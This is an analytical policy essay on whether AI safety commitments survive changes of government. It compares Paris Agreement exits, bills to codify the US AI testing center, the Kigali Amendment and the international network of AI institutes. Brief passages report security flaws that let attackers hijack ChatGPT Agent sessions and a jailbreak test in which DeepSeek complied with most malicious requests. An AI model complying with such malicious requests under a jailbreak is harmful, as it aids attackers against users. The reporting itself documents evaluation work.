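| 4 November 2019 | Trump's government gives formal notice, on the first day the agreement allows |
| 4 November 2020 | The first exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden accepts the agreement again on his first day in office |
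| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders a second withdrawal on his first day back in office |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |

No president asked Congress to approve any of these steps. Koh argued that Congress should have a say in leaving Paris because it had known of the agreement and supported its background, but both exits went ahead without its input.

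The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was slow because a country cannot give notice until three years after it joins, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Together these periods took up nearly all of Trump's first term. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the second withdrawal took only the one-year notice period. A waiting period that starts when a country joins therefore delays withdrawal by the next government but not by later ones.

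Rejoining was even quicker, since Biden only had to sign and wait 30 days. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for only 107 days between November 2016 and January 2026. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which opposed it, and the United States never joined. Bradley and colleagues think the United States probably could not have joined the Paris Agreement either if the emissions target had been binding.

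A hypothetical example shows how much it can matter that an agreement is easy to rejoin. Suppose that friendly and hostile governments alternate every four years for sixteen years, starting with a friendly one, and ignore notice periods. An agreement that each president can join or leave without the Senate will be in force for eight years. A treaty that the first hostile president leaves, and that later presidents cannot get through the Senate again, will be in force for four. If the treaty is so hard to leave that even hostile presidents stay in, it will last all sixteen years. But if it had only an even chance of being approved, its expected time in force is eight years, the same as for the agreement that doesn't need the Senate.

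However, counting years of membership makes the US record under the Paris Agreement look better than it was. For nearly four and a half of the years in which the United States was a party, its president was trying to leave, and Trump's first administration repealed Obama's main regulation on power plants. Biden could rejoin in a month but had to start over on regulation. A similar interruption would do more damage in AI, because a testing institute that stopped work for four years would miss several generations of models and lose its staff to other jobs.

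Rejoining the Paris agreement may also be harder the second time. Only parties to the 1992 climate convention can join it, and Trump has ordered the US to withdraw from the convention as well. Once that takes effect, a president who wanted to rejoin Paris would first have to rejoin the convention, either by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote, as Galbraith suggests, or by winning the votes of 67 senators.

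## The case for writing AI institutes into law

Governments leave most of their joint work on AI to a few small testing institutes. If an institute loses its budget or staff, its agreements with other institutes can stay in force with nobody left to carry them out. Some legislators and companies therefore want codification, which means writing into statute a body or duty that so far rests only on an executive decision.

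### What a statute would add

A new president or minister can close an institute by order if no statute established it. If Congress created the institute, closing it takes another Act of Congress, which in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate. An administration probably won't go to that much trouble to abolish a small technical body it merely dislikes.

A statute also makes it easier for staff and foreign institutes to plan. People who can test advanced AI models can earn far more at the companies that build them, and the chance that their office will disappear after the next election gives them another reason not to work for the government. A foreign institute that designs its tests to match the American ones benefits from the effort only if the American institute is still running those tests several years later.

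Some protections require a statute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of the main bill to codify CAISI, would exempt information that AI companies share with the center from freedom-of-information requests. It would also bar federal, state and local agencies from using that information to regulate those companies. A commerce secretary alone could not give companies the same guarantee, because the right to request government records is set by statute.

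Congress can also make international cooperation one of the institute's duties. Officials who share test methods with Britain or Japan would then be following the law, and to stop them a new administration would have to defy it or get Congress to amend it. How much protection this gives depends on the wording, which differs among the American bills.

### How CAISI survived without a statute

Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety. She placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress had not asked for it, and it worked under NIST's general powers. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their new models before release.

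Congress came fairly close to writing the institute into law in 2024. A Senate committee approved one bill in July, and the House Science Committee approved another in September. In October, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofit groups asked congressional leaders to pass legislation before the end of the year. Neither chamber voted on either bill, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

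When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI a few weeks later, no statute protected the institute. Its director left in February. But Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, kept the institute, and in June 2025, FedScoop reported, he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also gave the center the new task of guarding against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Its partner institutes abroad were therefore working on testing with an agency whose job now included opposing some of their own governments' rules.

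MeriTalk described the center as having survived the transition with a changed name and mission. Opponents of codification could point out that it got through a hostile change of government without help from Congress, but it did so because one cabinet member found it useful. That same person could rewrite its mission without asking anyone, and a secretary who saw no use for it could have closed it just as easily. Its survival also looks less impressive in late 2026 than it did a year earlier, because the center now has a third name, no permanent director and no newly published research.

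### The bill that passed committee 29 to 0

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, took up codification again in 2026. On 18 June, he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) with one Democrat and three other Republicans. A week later, the House Science Committee amended the bill and approved it by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's record of the session, *Full Committee Markup*.

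The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of becoming law. The name would preserve the initials CAISI. The center would test American AI systems and those of foreign adversaries, help develop voluntary standards, and agree with companies on evaluations, some of them classified. It could not issue or enforce regulations. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary.

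The committee also added three tasks by voice vote: working on standards for AI agents, researching how to explain what models do, and tracking AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

Members disagreed mainly about money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. For fiscal 2026, Congress had appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress.

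The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat gave different reasons for supporting the center. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* connected it to Trump's AI Action Plan and to competition with China. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026) called it a bipartisan initiative to measure the risks of advanced AI.

The section of the bill that creates the center would expire five years after becoming law, so the center would be less permanent than the word "codify" suggests. If the bill became law in March 2027, the section would lapse in March 2032, a little over three years into the next president's term. Opponents would need a new law to abolish the center before then, but after that date it would have no statutory basis unless supporters passed a new law. A sympathetic commerce secretary could presumably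 still keep it going by executive decision, which is how it operates today.

### Would the law require work with foreign institutes?

H.R. 9363 would permit international work but not require it. The director "may" share information, collaborate and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). The center would have to report to Congress every year on its budget, its goals and the state of international competition, but not on its work with partner institutes.

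Two other texts go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would make the director responsible for testing models with allies, coordinating with counterpart institutions so that research and testing standards are compatible, and, with the State Department, coordinating American participation in international AI forums. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would make joint testing and coordination with counterparts functions that the center "shall carry out".

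| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act (draft) | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with foreign institutes | Permitted | Required | Required |
| Money authorized for the center | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | No sum in the section that creates the center |
| Expiry of that section | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | None |

The stronger wording would still leave a reluctant director a lot of discretion. None of the three provisions creating the center mentions the Network, and a director could claim to have "coordinated" with foreign counterparts after a few video calls. A foreign institute would have little chance of getting an American court to order the center to do more. The duty would mainly help officials inside the center who wanted to continue the work and members of Congress, who could ask at a hearing why the center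 had not done what the law required.

The Senate bill could also hinder joint testing, because only the center and the company concerned could have access to material the company had marked as confidential. A British team that wanted to examine the same unreleased model would have to get its own access from the company. H.R. 9363 is less restrictive. It bars the center from making company information public without consent, but not from sharing it with a partner government.

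### Where the bills stand in December 2026

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have gone any further since the committee approved it. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed no vote by the full House as of late August, though the bill had gained three more cosponsors. Rep. Zoe Lofgren had hoped for a vote before this Congress ends, according to a statement from her office. If the bill has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as the two bills of 2024 did, and its supporters will have to introduce it again, whereas a treaty waiting in the Senate carries over to the next Congress.

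Supporters could try to attach the text to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). It is unclear whether the final version will include the center.

The rules for AI developers in the Great American AI Act draft have moved separately. In July, Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing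 for a September committee session on the bill (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Separating the center from the rest of the draft probably improved its chances. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which safety groups immediately attacked. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the idea a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The center on its own faced no such opposition on the committee. But a small, uncontroversial bill may also lack a supporter powerful enough to get it time on the House floor.

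Democrats take over the majority in January. After the election, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The new majority might prefer a broader AI law to a bill that deals only with the center, which would again risk tying the center to contested provisions.

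### What other countries' institutes rest on

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. In November 2024 the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised legislation to put it at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced an AI bill when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September 2026. Even without a statute, the institute has survived a change of governing party. A Conservative prime minister set it up, and Labour kept and funded it.

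A statute would also protect the institute less in Britain than in the United States, because a government with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal an Act without the opposition's votes. It would still offer some protection, because repeal would take months and ministers would have to defend it in public.

Japan's government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body established by statute. An AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and committed the state to international cooperation, but it did not write the institute into law. Japan has changed prime minister twice since the institute opened, but the Liberal Democratic Party has led every government in that time, so these changes have barely tested whether the institute can survive a change of government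 without its own statute.

South Korea has gone further than Britain or Japan. Its institute opened in November 2024 at a government-funded research laboratory, and a month later the National Assembly passed a general law on AI, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The law allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, and it lists international exchange and cooperation among the institute's tasks. H.R. 9363, by contrast, would require the Commerce Department to set up the American center.

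South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the election that followed, and the law took effect on schedule in January 2026. The law outlasted a change of president, but Lee's party already had a majority in the Assembly when it passed and had helped to write it.

The European Commission created the EU's AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted later that year, gave the Office a role in supervising the most capable models. The Commission could reorganise the Office, but removing its role from the Act would require both the European Parliament and the member states' ministers to agree. The Office is probably the hardest of these bodies to abolish, partly because companies and national regulators depend on its work. The Great American AI Act draft would have given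 the American center a similar position by having it license the auditors of large AI developers.

### Authorization is not money

Even if H.R. 9363 became law, the center might not receive $20 million a year, because the amount for fiscal 2027 depends on a separate appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* covers NIST along with the Justice Department, NASA and the census, totaling about $81 billion. A small AI center has to compete with them for funding every year.

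Congress can appropriate much less money than it authorizes. In 2022 it authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2024, but it later appropriated only about $9.1 billion for that year.

An administration may also decline to spend what Congress appropriates. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. The justices thought the aid groups bringing the case probably had no right to sue under the law that restricts such withholding. If that view holds, a research group that lost its grant from an AI institute would have trouble forcing the government to pay.

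The Great American AI Act draft would partly protect the center's funding by letting it charge fees to large AI developers and their auditors and spend the proceeds without a further appropriation. The center could then have some income even if Congress cut its budget to nothing. But under the draft the director "may" set fees, and so could choose not to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator funded by the Federal Reserve instead of by Congress, had this problem in February 2025, when its new acting head told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

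Staffing is just as hard to guarantee. H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law, but it sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves, so it would not have prevented the vacancy that began in July 2026. The secretary "may" appoint other staff, and the bill sets no minimum number.

### The Institute of Peace

In 2025, the Trump administration closed or shrank several bodies that Congress had created by statute. The United States Institute of Peace is a useful comparison for an AI institute because it was small, did much of its work abroad and had stronger legal protection than any of the CAISI bills offers. Congress founded it in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation. Its board had to include members of both parties, and the president could remove the appointed members only for reasons such as a felony conviction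 or persistent neglect of duty, or on the recommendation of other board members or of congressional committees.

In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Institute and three other small bodies to eliminate whatever the law did not require and to cut the rest to the "minimum presence and function required by law". In March the White House dismissed the appointed members of the board. The remaining members, who held seats because of their government posts, replaced the Institute's president. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, entered the headquarters with police help, and by the end of the month the new management had fired nearly all of the American staff.

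The ousted board members sued. On 19 May federal judge Beryl Howell ruled that the Institute did not exercise the president's executive power, that the removals had broken the 1984 law, and that everything the new management had done was void. The old leadership returned to the building two days later. On 27 June an appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case. The three judges thought that the Institute did exercise executive power, because it worked on foreign conflicts on behalf of the United States, so the president could probably remove its board at will. The administration retook control and dismissed the staff a second time. In December the State Department put Trump's name on the Institute, although the 1984 law gives it a different name.

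The statute gave the Institute's leaders grounds for a lawsuit, which won them 39 days. The staff of the AI Safety Institute would have had no such grounds if Lutnick had closed it. Even under H.R. 9363, CAISI's leaders would be in a weaker position than the Institute's, because the center would belong to the Commerce Department and its director would have no protection against dismissal. The appeals court's reasoning also makes independence a less promising solution, because an AI institute that tests models with foreign governments would be doing international work for the United States too.

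The wording of the February order shows why it matters whether a bill uses "may" or "shall". If a later president applied the same order to a center created by H.R. 9363, officials would have to keep some version of the model evaluations, which the bill requires, but they could legally end all cooperation with foreign institutes on the first day. Under the Senate bill, they would have to keep at least a token amount of that cooperation.

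A gutted institute is also easier to revive if its statute survives. If Congress leaves the 1984 law in place and supplies the money, a later president can appoint a new board and rehire staff without new legislation.

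## The case for commitments that both parties can support

The law that created the Institute of Peace gave its leaders grounds to sue, but no law could make the new administration want to keep it. Another way to make a commitment last is to consider first who supports it and only then its legal form. Every government depends on a coalition of parties, voters and interests that keeps it in office. If the next government's coalition also wants a commitment, that government has a reason to keep it, even if it is only a summit statement. If the coalition opposes the commitment, a president can usually find a way to abandon it.

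### What a new coalition changes

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this idea on two-country military alliances. They used data from around the world to check whether countries left alliances before the scheduled end after a leader with different supporters took power. Bill Clinton succeeding George H. W. Bush was such a change, but Bush succeeding Ronald Reagan in 1989 was not, because the governing party stayed the same. These changes were associated with early exits in non-democracies between 1919 and 2001, but had no effect on the probability of an early exit in democracies.

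Alliances are often treaties, so their legal form might explain some of this stability. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) examined voting in the UN General Assembly, where a government can change its position without asking its legislature. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) then compared alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade, using a century of data on countries with more than 500,000 people. A new coalition made policy change more likely in all four areas, although for sanctions this was true only when the United States, which rarely drops them, was excluded. After a change of coalition, democracies were steadier than non-democracies in alliances, UN votes and sanctions, but in trade they changed course too.

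In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) attributed the greater consistency of democracies partly to the size of their leaders' coalitions. A democratic leader may need the support of half the voters, while an oligarchy may need only 5 percent of the population. If successive leaders drew their supporters at random, which is a simplification, about half of a new democratic leader's supporters would also have backed the previous leader, compared with one in twenty of a new oligarch's. The democratic leader would therefore have more reason to continue existing policies.

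Democratic leaders who do want change also face more obstacles. During Trump's first term, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. South African judges ruled that their government needed parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court, and the country stayed in.

Because voters do not choose leaders at random, two coalitions in a polarized country can each hold half the electorate and share almost no voters. Mattes warned that polarization could end the stability she and Leeds had found in democracies' foreign policy, especially if governments start undoing their predecessors' work for its own sake. The data end in 2018. In Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, Leeds suggested that Brexit and Trump's first-term changes might be exceptions, but that is harder to believe after Trump's second round of withdrawals.

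Voters may not punish such reversals either. Before the 2024 election, the political scientist Rachel Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary foreign crises. Half read about a President Harris and half about a President Trump. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) reports that people tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and disapprove of the same response by the other party's. A president who abandons a predecessor's promise would probably get similar support from their own party's voters.

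Myrick's account of the Iran nuclear deal shows how politicians can use this division. While Obama was still negotiating, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. The White House had hoped for support from moderate Republicans and did not get it. But Myrick also finds American foreign policy less polarized than that of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and lists technological competition among the areas where the parties still cooperate.

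The results on trade are a warning for AI policy because some AI commitments, like trade deals, would create obvious winners and losers, who lobby and vote accordingly. A small testing institute creates few of either, so it may survive a change of government, much as a country's voting habits at the UN do. A promise to delay powerful models or make companies pay for audits would be more like a trade deal, and its supporters would need allies in both parties who gain from it.

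### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment had some Republican support. It adds hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Nearly 200 countries agreed on it in October 2016, less than a month before Trump was first elected. A group of Republicans asked him to send it to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

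American chemical companies wanted the amendment because they were developing replacements for HFCs and expected to sell them around the world. In December 2020, Trump signed a domestic version into law as part of a large spending bill. This law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act), requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of HFCs by 2036. Its leading advocates in the Senate were Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. *Senate ratifies international climate deal on refrigerants* (Daly, 2022) reported that both senators' states were home to producers of the replacements.

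When Biden sent the amendment to the Senate in 2021, US law already covered nearly the same gases on the same schedule. In the statement *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, Capito (2022), the senior Republican on the environment committee, told colleagues that ratification would require no new legislation and give regulators no new powers. Howard (2022), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, told senators that the group might include the vote in its annual scorecard.

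The Kigali Amendment needed 64 votes from the 96 senators voting in September 2022, and it got 69. Democrats and the independents allied with them cast 48 of those votes. The other 21 came from Republicans, as Rooper (2022) noted in *The Kigali Amendment is a Win for Climate and U.S. Industry*. One of them was Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's secretary of state.

Supporters also presented the amendment as a way to compete with China. Just before approving it, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and to require the secretary of state to propose that the ozone treaties stop treating it as one. The *Kennedy statement on Kigali Amendment passage* said the amendment would keep China from dumping outdated products on the American market. But Dan Sullivan of Alaska, who requested the recorded vote on the China provision, voted against the amendment itself,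 as did John Barrasso, who had chaired the committee that developed the 2020 law.

Trump's January 2026 list of international bodies to leave did not include the Montreal Protocol, but on 21 May 2026 his Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxed a Biden-era regulation on which equipment may use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) lists later deadlines for supermarket systems and cold storage, among other uses. The agency maintained that it was still meeting the AIM Act's requirements. Columbia Law School's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations* distinguishes the Act's restrictions on particular uses from its phasedown of total production and consumption. The new rule changed the restrictions but left the phasedown in place.

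Many of the companies that had prepared for the old deadlines objected. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reported a backlash from American manufacturers. Trade groups sued, and one of them, the distributors' association HARDI, called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). HARDI argued that demand for HFCs would rise while the AIM Act was still reducing the supply (Contracting Business, *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*). In July, 18 Democratic-led states, Washington, D.C. and New York City also sued (SEJ, 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*).

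Industry was divided, though. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) notes that several other industry groups had petitioned or sued over the original rule. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rule enough, according to McKenna's *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026).

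Support from both parties seems to have protected the main commitment better than it protected the detailed rules for carrying it out. The 2020 statute must have helped too, but Congress passed it because industry and both parties wanted it. AI testing has no comparable group of companies with products to sell. Many companies supported writing the American institute into law in 2024, but few of them would lose much money if it closed. If a law first gave independent auditors enough business, they might defend AI rules as the chemical companies defended Kigali.

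### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

In 2025, the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February, JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three days later Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

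Kyle's department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". He presented the new name as a logical next step, though the timing suggests Labour also wanted to keep the institute acceptable to Washington.

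Howard Lutnick was more combative when he renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. He complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security", but he also used national security to justify the tests he kept.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or lost priority | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness, and tools for labelling AI-generated content |
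| Continued | Tests of advanced models for dangerous abilities | Voluntary agreements with companies, and tests for cyber and biological risks |
| Began | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and a fund for alignment research | Published comparisons of Chinese and American models, and opposition to burdensome foreign rules |

Some of the American changes came before the new name. In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had sent outside research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

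Much of the technical work changed less than these documents suggest. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that the British and American institutes were still testing their systems. The American team had found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

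The American center also published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that month. When testers used a common method for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as evidence of American superiority, but refusing to help with crimes is a safety issue. A center under Biden could have run the same test, and competition with China gave Republicans a reason to fund it.

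The new framing did not prevent the center's decline in 2026, even though its latest name includes both "innovation" and "super intelligence".

### Voters and the new Congress

Voters in both parties favour rules for AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The figures were 88 percent for Democrats and 79 percent for both Republicans and independents. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

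Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about whom to trust with the rules. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 36 percent of Democrats, had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Myrick's experiment would lead one to expect this sort of gap with Trump in office, and the gap might well reverse under a Democratic president. Neither figure shows support for an international commitment. Someone who wants rules for AI companies at home may still object to promising other governments that the rules will stay.

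Both surveys came before AI became a prominent election issue, but Congress had already shown some agreement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote prevented a new restriction but did not protect state laws, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Even a nearly unanimous Senate has limited influence over a president without a statute.

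Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI issues, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but these were jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races. The election gave the new members little mandate on joint testing with other countries.

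Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto what the new Congress passes, so any AI law before then will almost certainly need a Republican president's signature as well as Democratic votes. The AIM Act passed in similar circumstances in 2020, when Democrats held the House and Republicans held the Senate and the presidency. A law passed this way would have a better chance of surviving the 2028 election, because leaders of both parties would have accepted it.

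### What a shared framing leaves out

The easiest way to get both parties to support a commitment is to remove whatever either one dislikes. When Britain renamed its AI institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work. Testing AI for biological weapons risks does little for someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased system. If governments keep removing protections after each election, a commitment could last for decades while protecting people from fewer and fewer harms.

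The reasons that attract new supporters to a commitment can also limit what it does later. American legislators who fund AI testing to compete with China may oppose sharing test methods with Chinese scientists, even for risks that both countries face. A milder version of this problem arose in the Kigali vote, when senators attached a complaint about China to an agreement that depends on China cutting its own HFCs.

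Defenders of compromise reply that a narrower body that survives can take on more work later. The Montreal Protocol is their best example. In 1987 it covered eight chemicals and required only a 50 percent cut in the main group. Governments later tightened the limits and added many more substances, including, at Kigali, gases that do not damage the ozone layer. They could use existing meetings, scientific panels and a fund for poorer countries, which they would otherwise have had to negotiate from scratch.

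Smaller signs of this have appeared in AI. In July 2025, five months after its change of name, Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, which goes well beyond ordinary cybersecurity. In the United States, the House committee amended the bill on CAISI to include research on explaining what models do, then approved it unanimously.

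Expansion depends on experienced staff and access to models, however, and an institute can lose both without being closed. The first American institute took almost ten months from its announcement to reach its first testing agreements with companies. If its successor still has experienced testers and working agreements in 2029, a new government could add research on bias fairly quickly. Without them, it would have to start almost from the beginning, with models far more capable than those of 2023.

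## The case for international bodies that outlast a member's exit

When one country's institute loses its testers, institutes abroad may still have theirs. Supporters of international bodies therefore want governments to place commitments in a standing body. Such a body has a staff, a budget, regular meetings and other members, so the work can continue when one government loses interest, and a later government can return to it.

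### Why a government might stay, or return

Most of what international bodies do is too dull to interest politicians. When officials are working with foreign colleagues on how to score an AI test, they already have another meeting to prepare for, and a new minister gains little by cancelling it. This protects the work only as long as nobody senior is looking for things to cancel.

Leaving also has worse consequences for a government when a commitment has many members. A government that leaves a ten-member body disappoints nine partners at once, rather than the one it would disappoint by dropping a two-country memorandum. It also gives up all the benefits of membership to escape the part it dislikes. The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that other countries and market analysts trust a state less after it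 has left an international organisation (IO).

A body that survives a member's exit can also let that member return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, under Ronald Reagan, rejoined in 2003, left again in 2018 and rejoined in 2023. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), one reason for the latest return was to stop China from gaining influence over global standards in America's absence. UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, while the United States was outside, so the Biden administration could join that work without starting it. Under Trump, the United States is due to leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026.

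### The Network after Biden

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the best test of this argument in AI so far, although no member has left and it has only had to cope with a member's waning interest. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement (2024) set out four areas of work: research on advanced models, common ways of testing them, shared approaches to interpreting the results, and help for countries at every level of development to take part. The statement describes what the members "plan" and "intend" to do, often only "as appropriate", and it created no secretariat or budget.

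The American institute ran the Network's first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, with the British and Singaporean institutes. A second exercise in February 2025 covered several languages and cybersecurity. In July 2025 the Network published results from a third, on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers looked at fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), lists participants from every member except the United States, perhaps because the Trump administration was remaking the American institute at the time. American officials did attend a meeting of the Network's directors in July 2025, according to the Australian Government. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examined all three exercises, found no later exercise that the Network had published.

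In December 2025 the American center hosted the members in San Diego. They removed "safety" from the Network's name, as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new focus on measurement as a response to the pace of AI development. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave more political reasons for American participation: promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

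The members' agreements since then have been modest. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported in February 2026 that members wanted evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they start, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. The members left open whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. In 2024, helping governments understand such harms had been one of the main reasons for setting up the Network.

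In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). It covers how independent evaluators can run tests that software can mark automatically, but not attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or studies of how much AI helps people carry out a task. The Australian Government quickly issued the guidance domestically in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

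The guide builds on earlier guidance, especially a draft that the American center released for public comment. This gives the United States a reason to stay, because membership spreads its methods to nine other governments at little cost. The other members have probably also kept the United States in by choosing work that the Trump administration could support. The Network has therefore lasted better than the programme its members announced in 2024.

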